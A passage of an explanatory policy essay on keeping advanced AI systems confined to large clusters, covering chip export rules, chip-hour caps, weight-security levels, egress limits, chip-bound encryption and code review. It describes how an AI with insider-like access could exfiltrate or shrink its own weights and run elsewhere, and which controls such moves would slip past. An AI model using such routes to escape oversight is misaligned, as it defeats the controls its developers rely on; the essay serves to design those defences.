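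The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. BIS used to say that renting out computing power was not an export, and it supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it authority over such rentals. The House of Representatives passed the bill 369 to 22 in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026), but it had not become law when BIS issued the rule.

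*US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland, December 2026) reported that congressional leaders had agreed to attach two relevant bills to the annual defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would limit Chinese companies' remote access to chips, and the Chip Security Act includes location checks. Nvidia also announced that it would require "neoclouds", firms that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use its location-tracking software if they are outside the United States. According to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026), the company also demands neoclouds' customer lists before it allocates any chips.

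The Cato Institute's *A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use* objects to broad identity checks across the AI industry. It argues that they would threaten privacy and free speech, that regulators could not easily tell risky security work from routine work, and that companies might avoid such work to escape scrutiny. Governments have also not properly tested alternatives such as heavier penalties and better enforcement. These objections are strong against checks on chatbot users but much weaker against checks on a customer who rents 750 H100s, because that customer would pay about $13 million a year at Erdil's price and the provider would normally know who they were anyway.

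Limits inside a laboratory would do more to prevent self-optimisation. Ansari describes a proposal for cloud companies to add up each customer's chip-hours, without looking at the customer's code or data, and issue a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold. The sixteen-chip distillation of Large 4, for example, would take at least about 27,000 chip-hours but use only 0.4% of the computation in the EU's threshold, so a laboratory would have to set its own limits far lower.

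If the laboratory's scheduling software stopped any job that passed 1,000 chip-hours without a named employee's approval, it would stop the distillation on the third day. It would also stop an ordinary experiment that ran on eight chips for more than five days, and researchers would have to wait for permission more often. That seems a minor inconvenience for a company worried about its own AI system.

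### Model weights

Someone who steals the weights doesn't need the owner's chips. The usual scale for the security of stored weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research institute RAND. It defines five levels according to which attackers a developer should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals who try easy targets |
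| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
| SL4 | The most capable state agencies, in their routine operations |
| SL5 | The same agencies, in their top-priority operations |

In May 2025 Anthropic introduced a security standard called ASL-3 with its model Claude Opus 4. The company said the standard should stop criminal groups and most other attackers, but not the most capable states or sophisticated insiders. The exception for insiders matters because an AI system that writes its developer's code and has access to the developer's computers is in much the same position as an employee.

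The Anthropic standard also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. This works because the text a model writes is tiny compared with its weights. On 128 H100s, the 10-trillion-parameter model could run about 200 agents, which together would write at most 40 KB a second. If the network let out no more than that, copying the 5 TB of weights would take four years instead of eleven hours. A single limit for a whole data centre would be much weaker, because 300,000 agents could write up to 60 MB a second, which is fast enough to copy the weights in less than a day. Tight limits also slow down engineers who have good reasons to move weights between sites.

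Developers could go further and make the weights unusable on any chip they had not approved. They would encrypt the weights, so that a stolen file would be useless without the decryption key, and keep that key on a separate server. When a chip starts up, it checks that its basic software carries the manufacturer's signature. It then sends the server a report of what it is running, signed with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. If the server accepts the report, it releases the decryption key, and the chip decrypts the weights inside protected memory that even the machine's owner can't read.

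Some of the necessary hardware is already on sale. The table follows Ansari's April 2026 review, and its last three entries do not yet have working prototypes.

| Control | State of development |
|---|---|
| Protected memory and signed reports on a single H100 | On sale |
| The same protection across several chips at once | Not in the products reviewed; Nvidia has suggested it for its next generation |
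| Licence that cuts a chip to 1% of its speed when it expires | Design; Intel sells a similar switch for paid features |
| Guard processor in a tamper-proof case, which checks everything the AI chip does | Design; strong physical security could take several years |
| Off-switches spread across the chip | Detailed circuit design |

Protection on one chip is not enough for the largest models, because they don't fit on one chip. An H100 can hold about 160 billion parameters at 4 bits, less than a sixth of Large 4. If someone breaks the encryption method built into a chip, the owner also has to replace the chip. Licences and off-switches could let whoever issued the licences disable other countries' data centres, so Ansari expects many governments to refuse them.

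Binding weights to chips would stop an AI system from running its existing weights elsewhere. To prevent self-optimisation, the developer would also have to encrypt every new set of weights, including those of any smaller model the system had helped to train. Neither measure is possible for open-weight models, which anyone can already download in readable form.

The US has loosened its export rules for model weights. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the government never enforced, had created an export classification for the weights of certain AI models. Morrison Foerster reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed that classification in the same rule that restricted rented chips.

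### Code and training runs

Developers let AI systems work on the software that trains and runs them because it saves money, as AlphaEvolve did for Google. Banning all such work would give up these savings and do little to keep models confined to large clusters, since faster code does not make the weights smaller. The changes that could let a model run elsewhere require access to its weights or a training run. Restricting that access would be more effective than a complete ban and would cost less.

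A developer can let an AI system propose a code change without letting it apply the change. The system edits a separate copy of the code, automatic tests check the result, and a person with permissions that the system lacks approves it. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, so careful human review of every line would use up much of the time this saves. People could more realistically review just the small part of the code that loads weights, starts training jobs or grants permissions.

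AI companies' safety frameworks have mostly called for testing whether a model can improve itself, rather than listing what it may not access or change. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds for this ability. A model reaches "High" if it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, and OpenAI must then strengthen its security. It reaches "Critical" if, among other possible signs, it can produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that took in 2024. OpenAI says it would then halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. The thresholds do not determine whether a model below them may edit its own training code.

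Ansari describes proposals for stricter control of training runs, in which a cluster would start a large run only after several parties, perhaps governments, had signed it with cryptographic keys. Nobody has built a prototype, and it is unclear who would hold the keys or what would happen if one party did not reply. If only large runs needed signatures, the sixteen-chip distillation would go ahead without any. A company could do something simpler today by requiring two employees to approve each run.

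### Research on efficiency

Controls on chips become less effective as algorithms improve, so the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement would also restrict research into better algorithms. Governments might hope to avoid restricting research by limiting the hardware available to researchers, a rule that would be easier to enforce.

One option is to give each researcher or developer a computing budget, for example 10²¹ FLOP a month, which a single H100 at peak speed would use up in 12 days. Barnett tested limits of this kind on the 36 innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The published experiments behind the transformer took only 4% of that monthly budget, and those behind the original FlashAttention took 62%. Barnett concludes that limits on computation would probably need support from the law to slow research much. Barnett also doubts that US export controls do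 much to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, because they already have enough chips for this kind of work.

Limits on chips might even undermine themselves. Researchers who were short of chips would look for methods that need few of them, and Barnett thinks these methods could be especially useful for training AI systems with little computation.

A direct ban on efficiency research would be hard to enforce. Inspectors can count chips, but a new algorithm may start as a few pages of mathematics and a test on one machine. Governments would also have to decide which research to ban. For instance, FlashAttention makes large models cheaper to run, but it also saves electricity in every data centre that uses it. Under a broad ban, much ordinary computer science would need a licence, including the work of people who never train a large model.

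Cheaper AI has large benefits too. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. Falling costs let universities and small companies study and use models that only a few firms could once afford, and let people run models at home without sending their data to anyone. Barnett accepts that restrictions would delay AI's benefits as well as its risks, but thinks some delay is probably worth it.

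The drawbacks of a ban seem too great for today's models. The case for one would be stronger if a system could cause a catastrophe, because a limit on hardware alone would then fail within years. Commercial secrecy already slows the spread of new methods somewhat. OpenAI published the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing comparable for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues say such advances now spread mainly through leaks, rediscovery and staff who change jobs. But secrecy does not restrain the developer's own AI system if it can read the company's research.

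### How much time confinement buys

A limit on large clusters would confine an AGI for a while if one copy needed 1,250 H100s. If the hardware it needed fell by a factor of between 1.7 and 10 a year, the range discussed earlier, one copy would fit below BIS's limit of about 750 H100s after three months to a year, and below the limit of 16 H100s in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft after two to eight years. Both periods could be much shorter if the owner used the AGI to reduce its own hardware needs.

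Pilz and colleagues suggest that governments use that time to require developers to test their most advanced models for dangerous abilities and share the results, and to pay developers to build defences if the market does not. Some defences would need new legal powers. A system that protects computer networks might need permission to act on them without waiting for human approval, and one that protects people from manipulation might have to read their private messages. Other measures, such as checks on laboratory equipment and on orders for synthetic DNA, require no advanced AI. These seem the most dependable because they work whichever model an attacker uses.

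Defenders may not be able to use the whole period in which a new ability is confined to large data centres, because they can start preparing only once someone notices it. Developers do not always find everything a model can do before they release it. If a dangerous ability went unnoticed for six months, and small open models caught up in 6 to 12 months, defenders would have at most six months left.

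Some dangerous abilities may never be confined to large data centres. Pilz and colleagues warn that specialised biology models could help someone design a weapon without needing much computation. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, which one H100 at peak speed could do in 28 hours.

The next table compares ways confinement could end for the 10-trillion-parameter model, which needs 64 H100s. The last row assumes that algorithms become three times more efficient each year and that the computation a dollar buys doubles every two years, as Pilz and colleagues report for AI chips.

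| What ends the confinement | Time it takes | Hardware needed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steals the weights over a gigabit connection | 11 hours | 64 H100s |
| The developer publishes the weights | As long as each download takes | 64 H100s |
| Others publish a small model that scores as well | 6 to 12 months | One gaming card |
| Better methods make the model eight times smaller | 10 months to nearly 4 years | One server with eight H100s |
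| Training an equal model becomes 100 times cheaper | A little over 3 years | A training cluster at a hundredth of the original cost |

Theft and release are so much faster because they skip the research. They also can't be undone. Once Meta released the weights of Llama 2 in July 2023, it could no longer withdraw the model or change the terms for people who already had it. A developer that keeps the weights and sells access over the internet can still add safeguards or cut off a customer.

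A thief would still need 64 H100s to run the model, which rules out most individuals. But the attackers most likely to defeat strong security are states, and many of them already have clusters of that size. The hardware requirement hardly hinders those states, so confining the model depends mostly on keeping its weights secure.
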